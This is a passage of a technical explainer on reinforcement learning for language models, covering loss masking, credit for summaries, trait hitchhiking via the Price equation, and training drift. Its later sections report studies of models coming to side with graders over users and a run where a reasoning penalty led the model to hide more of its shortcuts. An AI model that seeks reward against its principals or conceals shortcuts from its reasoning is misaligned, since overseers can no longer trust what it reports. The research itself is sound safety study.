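Khatri and colleagues use a simpler rule of permanently removing a prompt from training once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. This raised the performance ceiling in their tests. Permanent removal is riskier for prompts that the model always fails. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of queries went from equal to mixed rewards during training.

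Under any such rule, the model's outputs determine which prompts it trains on later. The rule also replaces the average over the original prompts with one that gives more weight to prompts of medium difficulty. Accuracy on a fixed, uniformly chosen set of prompts, split by initial difficulty, shows whether the model is getting worse on the prompts that get less weight.

### Masking text that the model did not write

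Search results, error messages and retrieved documents have no score term, so their masks should be 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for prompts in direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Leaving tool results in the loss creates a gradient where none should exist. Suppose a search returns "found" or "not found" with equal probability, the rollout succeeds only after "found", and the model assigns each reply a probability of 0.5. The true gradient is zero because the model's parameters do not affect the search engine. With the reply in the loss and a baseline of 0.5, the gradient on the logit for "found" is 0.25. This update makes the model more likely to write "found" itself, which could teach it to invent results.

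Masked text still receives gradients through attention, and it can also change the size of the update if the code divides the loss by the length of the whole sequence. A rollout with long search results then gets a smaller update than one with short results. The simplest check is to print a few rollouts with the mask beside each token and log the number of tokens in the denominator.

### Excluding truncated and malformed responses

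A response that hits the length cap usually has no final answer to grade. Counting it as a failure can penalize sound reasoning just for being too long. *DAPO* therefore sets the mask to 0 for the whole response, which accounts for the rise from 30% to 36% in the table.

The exclusion also removes the penalty for running too long. In the two-token model, an answer after *b* is correct 20% of the time. Suppose there is also a small chance that the model runs on to the cap instead of answering. With a baseline of 0.5, answering has an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Running on has an advantage of −0.5 if it counts as a failure, but contributes 0 if the trainer excludes it. Exclusion therefore makes running on better than answering, and training moves the policy towards it whenever the model is on a poor path.

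The same reasoning applies to answers that the grader cannot parse. Excluding a rollout is harmless only if the cause, such as a server failure, has nothing to do with what the model wrote. A timeout caused by the model's own code doesn't qualify.

The warning sign is a growing share of truncated or malformed responses, especially on hard prompts. Accuracy can rise at the same time if it is calculated without these responses, so the log should also include accuracy with them counted as failures.

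*DAPO* later replaced the sudden cut-off with a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480. A response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. The penalty restores the incentive to finish, but also discourages long solutions that would have succeeded. In a group where every response fails, it could make length the only source of differences in reward, but DAPO avoids this by filtering groups on correctness instead of total reward.

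Khatri and colleagues interrupt long reasoning by inserting a sentence saying that time is up, which forces the model to answer so that every response can be graded. The model didn't choose the inserted sentence, so it must be masked out of the loss, as tool results are. Treating a truncated response as a failure is accurate if users will face the same length limit. If they will have more room, the cap makes training optimise for the wrong conditions, and raising it fixes this but takes more computing power.

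### Summaries and notes that the model reads later

An agent on a long task can run out of context. In a common solution, the model writes a summary, the software clears the earlier text, and the model continues from the prompt and the summary. The summary is first an output of the model and then part of its input.

Within one rewarded rollout, the score-function estimator can credit the summary like any other text the model writes. Suppose *a* and *b* in the two-token model are two possible summaries, and the answer comes after the context has been cleared. The gradient for u is still 0.15. Only the score route connects the answer to the computation that produced the summary, because the network rereads the summary from scratch and gradients through attention stop at the start of the new context.

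The code has to preserve this arrangement. Trainers often store the text before and after the summary as separate sequences, and three mistakes are then easy to make:

- If only the last sequence gets the reward, the summary gets no credit.
- If the copy that the model reads is not masked, the trainer counts the summary twice, the second time as if the model had written it without seeing the original text.
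- If each sequence counts as a separate response in the group average, a rollout that the model split into ten parts has ten times the influence of an unbroken one.

If an agent instead saves a note for another rollout, such as advice in a file that it opens on its next task, the note becomes part of the later rollout's prompt. The later rollout's reward then trains the model to use the note but not to write it. If *a* and *b* are notes and a second rollout gives the answer, v_a and v_b still get their gradients of 0.08, but u gets 0 instead of 0.15. The note affects the later reward just as much as before, but the estimator leaves this effect out because the objective counts each rollout's reward separately.

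The trainer can restore the missing gradient by recording which note each later rollout read and adding that rollout's reward to the return of the rollout that wrote the note. It must add the reward, not the advantage. If eight rollouts read note *a* and the trainer subtracts their mean reward from each reward, the eight advantages add up to zero, however useful the note was. Comparing notes fairly requires rollouts that read different notes for the same task.

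This takes extra sampling and bookkeeping. The trainer has to keep the rollout that wrote a note until the rollouts that read it finish, and by then the policy may have changed enough to need importance ratios. When a later rollout reads many notes, each note also gets credit or blame for the effects of the others, which adds noise. Researchers can log the average reward for each note to check at least whether notes differ in value, and so whether the missing credit matters enough to justify the extra work.

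## Measuring which unrewarded behaviours change

A trait is any measurable property of a response, whether or not the reward depends on it. An update changes the probability of whole responses, so rewarding correct answers also affects the other traits those answers share. If correct answers tend to be longer or more polite than wrong ones, training can make the model's responses longer or more polite, even though the grader checks neither.

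Developers can measure this effect by comparing the probabilities of the same responses before and after an update. No gradient estimator can remove it, because it occurs even with the exact gradient of the expected reward.

### The Price equation for one update

Let P(y) be the probability of a response before an update, P′(y) its probability afterwards, and s(y) its trait score, such as 1 for a polite response and 0 for any other. The trait level T is the average score, Σ_y P(y)·s(y). Each response has a multiplier

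ω(y) = P′(y) / P(y)

This is the importance ratio between two successive policies. Under the old policy it averages to 1, because the new probabilities also sum to 1. If the score of a response can itself change by Δs during the update, the change in the trait level is

ΔT = E[ω·(s + Δs)] − E[s] = (E[ω·s] − E[ω]·E[s]) + E[ω·Δs]

The bracket is a covariance, so

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived it for language model training in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the responses that gain probability have higher trait scores than those that lose it. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as politeness, because the same response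 gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose four responses are equally likely, the first three have the trait, and the update multiplies their probabilities as follows.

| Response | Trait | Old probability | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

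The trait level rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The average of ω·s is (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.80, and subtracting 1 × 0.75 gives a covariance of 0.05, which is the whole change. The multipliers could come from rewarding correctness, with responses 1 and 2 correct and the others wrong. In that case, the trait becomes more common even though response 3 had it and was wrong.

The transmission term matters when the trait is inside the network, such as the strength of a signal while the model reads response 3. If the update weakened that signal from 1 to 0.5, the term would be 0.25 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.1, and the trait level would fall to 0.70.

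An update does not affect which prompts the model receives, so the multipliers average to 1 for each prompt separately, and the selection term is the average of the covariances within prompts. Long responses may fail more often across a dataset because hard problems need them, but this does not affect the selection term, which compares only responses to the same prompt. A trait that all responses share, or that none has, has zero covariance with the multipliers, so selection cannot change it.

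None of this depends on tokens being discrete. With continuous outputs, integrals replace the sums and the equation is the same.

Soubki and colleagues call an unrewarded trait a hitchhiker if its selection terms over a run don't average to zero. They first demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality determined each response's chance of a reward. The trait was correlated with quality but never affected the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

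### Models that learn to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control had no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

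The trait was the influence of wrong hints. For each of 512 test questions they prepared two versions with different wrong hints, then compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another. With three runs per condition, the results were:

| Training hints that were correct | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
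|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The control correctly answered 99% of the test questions that had no hint, so the model could learn the task without any shortcut. The sum of the selection terms over a run estimates the total change in hint-following. Averaged over the three runs, this estimate was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint.

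Hint-following is a less pure example of hitchhiking than the simulated trait because it helps cause the reward during training. When 75% of hints are right, copying the hint earns the reward 75% of the time. Copying becomes a fault only on test questions with wrong hints. A stricter test would use a trait that cannot affect correctness, such as the choice between two equally good formats.

The split between runs in the same condition suggests that chance early in training can determine which behaviour becomes dominant. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, similarly found that 60 runs from one starting model all ended somewhat differently.

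### Features inside the network

Traits can also be internal to the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Soubki and colleagues applied one to layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and scored each response by a feature's highest activation anywhere in the response. Before training, they picked 15 of the 32,768 features: the five most positively correlated with reward, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation.

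They then trained the model on GSM8K for 20 updates, changing only the layers above layer 12, so the same text always produced the same features and the transmission term was zero. Features generally moved in the direction of their correlation's sign, but most of this movement ended by the fifth update, while accuracy kept improving. Across three runs, the predicted and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

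Freezing the lower layers makes the measurement easier to interpret but leaves half of the equation untested. In ordinary training every layer changes, and the network may come to represent the same concept in a different direction. A falling score could then mean that the trait has faded, or only that the score still uses the old direction.

### What a close match can establish

The 0.98 correlation between prediction and measurement is less impressive than usual because the Price equation is an identity. With exact probabilities and zero transmission, it must hold for any update. The experiments confirm that a few thousand sampled responses are enough to estimate its terms. They don't show that the change could have been predicted beforehand, because computing ω requires the new policy. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting.

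The covariance estimate is more precise than measuring a trait in separate samples before and after an update, because it scores the same responses under both policies, so most of the sampling noise cancels. Suppose half of all responses have the trait, and the multipliers for one update have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 512 responses, the covariance estimate has a standard error of about 0.001. Separate samples give a standard error of about 0.03, which would hide most single-update changes.

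This advantage shrinks as responses get longer, because the spread of ω grows. Comparing adjacent checkpoints helps keep the spread small. The responses should also be fresh, because an update directly raises the probability of the successful responses it trained on, so a covariance computed on the training batch would exaggerate the effect on new text.

In the hint experiment, this meant sampling 2,048 test responses for every 128 used for training. The overhead would be small in a large run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a run that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

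### From accounting to a forecast

To predict a change, we need to know which multipliers an update will produce. For a small step of size η along the gradient of the expected reward, g_R, the multiplier of a response is approximately

ω(y) ≈ 1 + η · G(y)·g_R

where G(y) is the response's score. Putting this into the selection term gives

ΔT ≈ η · g_s·g_R

where g_s is the gradient of the expected trait, computed exactly as if the trait were the reward. The trait rises if the two gradients point in similar directions, and stays put if they are at right angles.

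In the two-token model, suppose that responses starting with *a* use bullet points, those starting with *b* do not, and the grader ignores formatting. The share of responses with bullet points has a gradient of 0.25 with respect to u, and the reward has a gradient of 0.15. A step with η = 1 should therefore raise the share by 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. It actually rises by 0.0374, from 0.5 to 0.5374.

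In a real model, each response's multiplier depends on the rest of the batch as well as on its own reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the growth of one response as a sum over all the others, where each term is the other response's advantage times its coupling with the first. A response that fails can therefore become more likely because it resembles successful ones. Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of sum for single tokens to explain how credit cancels.

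### Why covariance with reward can mispredict the direction

A trait that correlates with reward among responses to the same prompt won't necessarily spread during training, because gradient descent updates shared weights, and some behaviours respond much more strongly than others to a small change in those weights. The correlation would correctly predict whether the trait spreads if training multiplied each response's probability by 1 plus a constant times its advantage.

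Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of working through the problem before answering and an independent 0.5 chance of rambling. Each behaviour adds one unit of length, but working through the problem raises the chance of success by 0.2, while rambling lowers it by 0.4. The covariance between length and reward is 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.05, so longer responses earn less reward on average.

Now suppose that raising the parameter for the first choice by 0.01 raises the logit for working through the problem by 0.03, while raising the parameter for rambling by 0.01 raises the logit for rambling by only 0.01.

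| Parameter | Gradient of reward | Gradient of length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working through | 3 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | +0.1125 |
| Rambling | 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.0250 |

The products sum to +0.0875, so training makes responses longer at first, even though the covariance is negative. The leverage counts twice because it increases both the parameter's step and the effect of that step on length.

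Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, give the general relation. It uses the Fisher information matrix, F = E[G·Gᵀ], the average product of the score with itself. A step of size ε along a unit direction v in the weights changes the policy by a KL divergence of about ½ε²·vᵀFv. The matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v_k, each with an eigenvalue μ_k that measures how sensitive the policy is to movement along it. In these terms,

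covariance of trait and reward = Σ_k z_k·r_k + remainder

initial rate of change of the trait = Σ_k μ_k·z_k·r_k

z_k and r_k measure how strongly the trait and the reward vary with the part of the model's behaviour that direction k controls. The remainder covers variation in the text that no change to the weights can influence to first order. In the example, working through the problem has μ = 2.25 and z·r = 0.05, and rambling has μ = 0.25 and z·r = −0.10. The plain sum of the z·r values is −0.05, and the sum weighted by μ is +0.0875, as before.

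This is consistent with the Price equation, which uses the covariance with ω, the multipliers that the update produces. In the example, length covaries positively with ω but negatively with reward.

### A test on response length

Lin and colleagues tested the relation on Qwen3-0.6B in three settings. In the first, the prompt template inserts an empty block where the model's reasoning would normally go, which discourages long reasoning. The second uses Knights & Knaves logic puzzles, and the third allows only 32 tokens for a direct answer. In the table, pairs of covariances come from separate halves of the problems.

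| Setting | Covariance of log length and reward | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, empty reasoning block | −0.0042 | Longer | 585 to 964 tokens by step 10 |
| Knights & Knaves | −0.0026 and −0.0056 | Longer | 3.2 times longer |
| MATH, 32-token limit | −0.0070 and −0.0063 | Shorter | 28.8 to 8.0 tokens by step 5 |

The covariance has the wrong sign in two of the three settings, while the Fisher-weighted relation has the right sign in all three. This is only modest evidence, since guessing would get all three signs right one time in eight. The relation also describes an idealised gradient step. In the first update of an actual run on MATH, Lin and colleagues found that the raw GRPO gradient slightly favoured shorter responses. They attribute the later growth in response length to pushes along the sensitive directions, which add up over many updates, while the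 opposing pushes are scattered and do not.

A further calculation supports the explanation. Rescaling the first gradient to reduce the influence of the most sensitive directions, while keeping the overall change in the policy the same size, removed 85–87% of the predicted lengthening but kept 87–96% of the predicted gain in accuracy. Growth in length was therefore mostly a side effect of which directions were most sensitive, at least for the first step. Over a whole run, the two effects were harder to separate, because strongly damping those directions shortened responses sharply but also reduced accuracy a lot.

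### One direction in the weights

Finding the most sensitive direction requires no rewards. Lin and colleagues had the untrained model answer problems, calculated the scores of its responses, and extracted the direction with the largest eigenvalue. Roughly 6,000 of the model's parameters, or one in 100,000, carry half of this direction's squared length. Moving along this direction raises the probability of words that signal reflection and lowers the probability of both the final answer box and the end of the response.

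They then shifted the original model's weights along this one direction, with no reinforcement learning. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by 13.77 percentage points and responses became 4.2 times as long. Random shifts of the same size changed accuracy by only about one point. The experiment still depended partly on rewards, because they took the size of the shift from a model that had already been through 40 steps of training. Shifting twice as far made many responses hit the length limit.

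Comparing with full training separates a habit the model already had from what the rewards added. Lin and colleagues split the weight change after 40 steps into the part in the six most sensitive directions and the rest, then added each part to the original model.

| Weights | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | about 580 |
| Shift along one direction | 57.8% | 2,465 |
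| Trained change, six directions only | 59.7% | 2,347–3,626 |
| Trained change, everything else | 51.5% | 699–970 |
| Full training | 70.4% | 2,395–2,964 |
| Training with the six directions blocked | 59.6% | 1,070–2,320 |

The six directions account for nearly all of the increase in length and about 60% of the improvement in accuracy. Much of the apparent learning to reason was the model resuming a habit that the prompt template had suppressed. The rest of the weight change improved accuracy by 7.5 points while adding few tokens. With shuffled rewards, the corresponding part of the change made the model worse, so the 7.5-point gain depends on correct rewards.

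Blocking the six directions during training did not stop responses from getting longer, because updates along other directions had some of the same effect. A developer who tries to hold a trait fixed by locking the weights most closely tied to it should therefore expect the trait to change somewhat through other weights, and should keep measuring the trait itself.

When Lin and colleagues made the model write more by suppressing the token that ends a response, most of the extra text came after the answer, and accuracy did not improve. The shift in the weights added text before the answer instead. The useful behaviour was therefore doing more work before answering, which also made the responses longer.

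The most sensitive behaviour differs in other models. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the top direction mainly affects answer formatting. Shifting the model along it towards shorter, better-formatted responses raised accuracy by 3.5 points. This figure is probably too high, because the best shift size was chosen on the same problems used to measure the result.

A forecast from the starting weights also becomes less accurate as training proceeds. By step 20, the gradients from different problems had largely stopped pointing in a common direction. The share of the gradient's squared length that was consistent across sets of problems had fallen from 11–22% to 1.5–3.6%. Growth in response length levelled off at about the same time, but more responses were also reaching the 4,096-token limit, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the weaker shared gradient from that of the limit. In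 one run, accuracy rose another 7.9 points by step 100 with little change in length.

### Varied training and seeking reward

Length is easy to measure and mostly harmless. A greater worry is that training might make models more likely to do whatever the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it in several training pipelines. The Price equation gives the total change in a trait, whereas they aim to identify the pressures behind that change so that developers can act on the cause.

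The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. To see why this could happen, suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, each multiplying the odds of any strategy that helped by 1.01. In a single environment, the odds of a strategy that works only there and of one that works anywhere both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so neither gains on the other. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local strategy gets 10 updates and its odds grow by about 10%, while the general strategy's odds still grow by a factor of 21,000. The general strategy would overtake the local ones even if its odds had started 10,000 times lower.

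*Physics of RL*, an informal forum post, finds the same pattern in a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to dominate. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line. A commenter on the post adds the condition that an update in one environment must transfer to the others. Otherwise a general strategy is just a collection of local ones, and variety gives it no advantage. The commenter also notes that a motivation could spread because it helps a model improve faster, even if it earns little reward at first.

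How often a model shows a behaviour before training also matters, because a common behaviour gets more reinforcement than an equally good rare one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as "rich-get-richer". This effect gives developers a reason to examine a model's behaviours before reinforcement learning begins, when undesirable ones may still be rare.

There is some direct evidence that models can move towards what their graders favour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

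*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Testing the prediction requires varying the number of environments while holding computing power fixed, which neither experiment did. The two models also differ in too many other ways for comparing them to settle the question.

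### Penalising a trait

If a trait is spreading and nobody wants it, the obvious response is to make it part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λ·s(y) from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To first order, the trait then changes at a rate of

g_s·g_R − λ·g_s·g_s

The second product is never negative, so a large enough λ always reverses the trend. In the example of the model that can work through a problem or ramble, a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length changes the trend in length from +0.0875 to −0.0375. It also slows the improvement in task reward, from 0.0325 to 0.015, because it discourages useful work along with rambling. A penalty on rambling alone would avoid this, if the grader could tell the two apart.

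The penalty acts on the trait as the grader measures it, which may differ from the behaviour developers care about. For example, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A reward for the answer already affects the reasoning tokens before it, but this penalty also acted directly on the reasoning's content.

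Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Of the shortcuts the model took, the share it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The share of unmentioned shortcuts can rise just because the model mentions fewer of the others, so we can check whether the fall in open discussion could explain the increase. Of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model mentioned about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the number of unmentioned shortcuts had stayed at 11, the number mentioned would have had to fall by 78% for the unmentioned share to reach 36.4%. A fall of 61% would bring the share to only 24%. Unmentioned shortcuts therefore probably became more frequent, provided that the amount of open discussion is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model mentioned.

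A developer who tracked only the wording would have recorded a large improvement. Detecting the other change requires measuring shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, such as by inspecting the code or answer the model submitted. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

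## Testing whether outputs steer later updates without being credited

A trait can spread during training because it accompanies reward, but it can also spread by chance. Each update depends on which responses the model happened to sample, so an output influences the updated parameters and, through them, later outputs. The policy gradient does not credit or blame an output for this cross-update effect.

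### Drift between equally rewarded outputs

Suppose a model chooses between two outputs, *a* and *b*, each of which always earns a reward of 1. As in the two-token model, u is the logit of *a* and starts at 0, so each output initially has a probability of 0.5. Each update uses one sampled output, no baseline and a step size of 1.

If the model draws *a*, the score for u is 0.5, so the update raises u to 0.5 and the probability of *a* to 0.62. If it draws *b*, u falls to −0.5 and the probability of *b* rises to 0.62. The expected update is zero, which is correct because every value of u earns the same reward. But each run makes one of these two updates, so u changes every time.

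The second draw is then more likely to repeat the first. About 27% of runs draw the same output five times in a row, compared with 6% if the probabilities had stayed at 0.5. In those runs, the probability of that output ends at 0.83.

A baseline of 1 removes this drift because both outputs then have an advantage of zero. Smaller steps only slow it. With a step size of 0.01, the first update moves u by 0.005, but the spread from random moves grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 updates spread u about as widely as one update with a step size of 1. The effect of a real difference in reward would grow in proportion to the number of updates, so over a long run it would usually exceed the drift.

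The baseline can also affect which policy training reaches. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) gives a case in which one baseline lowers the variance but sometimes leads to a worse policy, while another has higher variance and reaches the best policy with probability 1. With a low baseline, an update makes the sampled action more likely, so training can settle on an early choice. A high baseline makes the sampled action less likely, so the model keeps trying other actions.

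### Drift with a group baseline

A group baseline stops the drift only in groups where every answer gets the same reward. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the correct ones have positive advantages, and the update favours whichever correct answers the model happened to sample. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated GRPO with three correct answers that started equally likely. Over 300 steps, one of them came to dominate. When one answer started out more likely than the others, this happened faster and more predictably. Answers that became too rare to appear in the samples received almost no gradient and could not recover.

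This process starts by chance, but it continues even under the exact gradient. The average gradient on the logit of answer *k* is π_k(Q_k − V), where π_k is the answer's probability, Q_k is its expected reward, and V is the expected reward over all answers. Suppose *a* and *b* are both correct and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.2. V is then 0.8, so the gradients on the logits of *a* and *b* are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This rich-get-richer effect increases the lead of *a* even though *b* is just as good.

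This amplification comes from taking gradient steps on the logits. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses an idealised update in which an output's relative growth depends on its score, not on how common it already is. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally scored outputs then stays constant on average, and an entropy bonus pulls it back towards 1. Changing the update rule or adding a term that favours variety could therefore help keep several correct answers in use, whereas a more accurate estimate of the ordinary gradient would not be enough.

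Some reward schemes favour an answer once chance has made it more likely. In self-consistency training, the model is rewarded when its answer agrees with its other answers to the same prompt. An answer with a probability of 0.62 agrees with another sample 62% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.38 does so only 38% of the time, so the more likely answer gets more reward on average. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that, in an idealised version with n possible answers, almost every starting policy converges to one of n stable policies. With a strong enough pull towards equal probabilities, training can settle only at the uniform policy.

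Drift can also spread between prompts through the shared weights. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base on reasoning problems. As the models concentrated on a few answers to questions they had solved, their answers to unsolved questions became less varied too. Variety matters more for unsolved questions because the model still has to find a correct answer.

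### The gradient of performance after an update

An objective can credit an output for its effect on later training only if it includes performance after the update. Let g(y, θ) be the update direction that response y produces, usually its advantage times its score, and let α be the step size. The new parameters are θ′ = θ + α·g(y, θ), and the expected performance after the update is

F(θ) = E_y [ J(θ + α·g(y, θ)) ]

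As with the KL penalty, the product rule gives two terms:

∇F = E[ ∇log π_θ(y) · J(θ′) ] + E[ (I + α·∂g/∂θ)ᵀ ∇J(θ′) ]

where I is the identity matrix. The first term makes a response more likely if its update leads to a better model. The second holds the sampled response fixed and measures how the starting parameters affect the result.

Ordinary training computes neither term. It follows ∇J(θ), which credits a response only with its own reward. The next step follows the gradient at θ′ using only new responses, so the response that produced θ′ gets no further credit, however good or bad the new model is.

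The two-token model shows what the first term would add. The table gives the expected reward after one update from a single rollout, with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1. The expected reward before the update is 0.5.

| Rollout | Probability | Reward | Expected reward after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, correct | 0.4 | 1 | 0.546 |
| *a*, wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.487 |
| *b*, correct | 0.1 | 1 | 0.503 |
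| *b*, wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0.545 |

After *b*, training on a wrong answer results in a better model than training on a correct one, because it makes the model more likely to start with *a*. The first term therefore gives v_b, the logit of a correct answer after *b*, a gradient of −0.0033. On its own, this term would train the model to fail after *b* because failing there speeds up learning. The ordinary gradient for v_b is +0.08, so normal training makes correct answers after *b* more likely.

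The missing credit is small for a single update. When α is small, J(θ′) is approximately J(θ) + α·g(y, θ)·∇J(θ). The first term, J(θ), is the same for every response and averages out, so the missing credit shrinks in proportion to α. But every later rollout comes from the changed model, so an objective that counted rewards over thousands of later updates could give the effect much more weight.

### How meta-learning lost the term and recovered it

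Researchers in meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly, have worked with this gradient since 2017, when Finn and colleagues introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). MAML looks for starting parameters that perform well after a few updates on a new task. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) derives a two-term gradient for the reinforcement learning version of MAML.

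*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the original algorithm had only the second term, and introduces E-MAML, which adds the first. Samples drawn before the update then get credit for rewards earned after it, so the model can learn to explore in ways that make the update more useful. *MAME* (2019) describes the same omission, and *ES-MAML* (2019) calls the missing part "pre-adaptation credit assignment".

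The mistake was easy to make because supervised MAML doesn't need the missing term. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) explains that a programmer can usually backpropagate through the supervised update without any correction. In reinforcement learning, the distribution of the samples also depends on the parameters, so the same code gives a biased gradient. Restoring the term adds noise, and *MAME* reports high variance even with the estimator from *DiCE*, which is designed to preserve such dependences through repeated differentiation.

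Because of this omission, the loss neither trains a language model to exploit its influence on later updates nor penalises that influence. The two-token model therefore does not learn to fail after *b*. But if a response earns its reward and also makes the model worse at something the current batch does not test, the update still reinforces the response.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define useful terms for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from one that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. The paper stresses that the behaviour can still arise incidentally when the incentive is hidden. In language model training,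 this could happen through drift, or because the behaviour accompanies something else that the grader rewards.

### Outer loops that reveal the incentive

An outer loop compares the results of whole stretches of training and changes the learner accordingly, so it can reward effects that no single update credits. Krueger and colleagues tested this in two environments simple enough that a learner should pursue such effects if the incentive to do so is revealed to it.

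The first was a supervised prediction task with two random targets, both averaging zero. Predicting zero for both minimises the current error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target loses all its variance at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, so it lowers the total error over both steps whenever it removes more variance than that. The gradient of the current error reflects only the immediate increase, so it always pushes the prediction back to zero.

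In the second environment, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. Always cooperating would average 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE on immediate rewards only, which should teach it to defect.

Without an outer loop, both learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for later gains in both tests, although the loss and the rewards had not changed.

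Part of the reason is that the outer loop measures performance over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise the total reward over T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. They suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is receiving the benefit, so cooperative agents look better when agents are compared.

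This correlation can mislead a learner even when there is no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, to count only immediate rewards. In three of five runs, it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. REINFORCE avoided the mistake because, for given parameters, its current action was independent of the previous one. Both learners were meant to ignore future rewards, so that setting alone does not guarantee that the incentive stays hidden.

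A simulated news recommender gave a less artificial example. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more of this change only once accuracy passed 60%. The simulation assumed that articles affect users in these ways, so the experiment does not measure how strong such effects are on real platforms.

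Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner receives the later benefit of each action. This brought behaviour close to the intended level in both simple tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and T = 1. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender.

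Language model developers run a weak outer loop whenever they compare several training runs and continue with the best one. That choice favours anything that improved the final score, including effects on later updates that the gradient never credited. Choosing one run out of 16 is only as selective as four successive choices between two, while the gradient acts at each of thousands of updates. Automated searches over many short runs would apply more selection pressure.

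### Objectives that include a learning step

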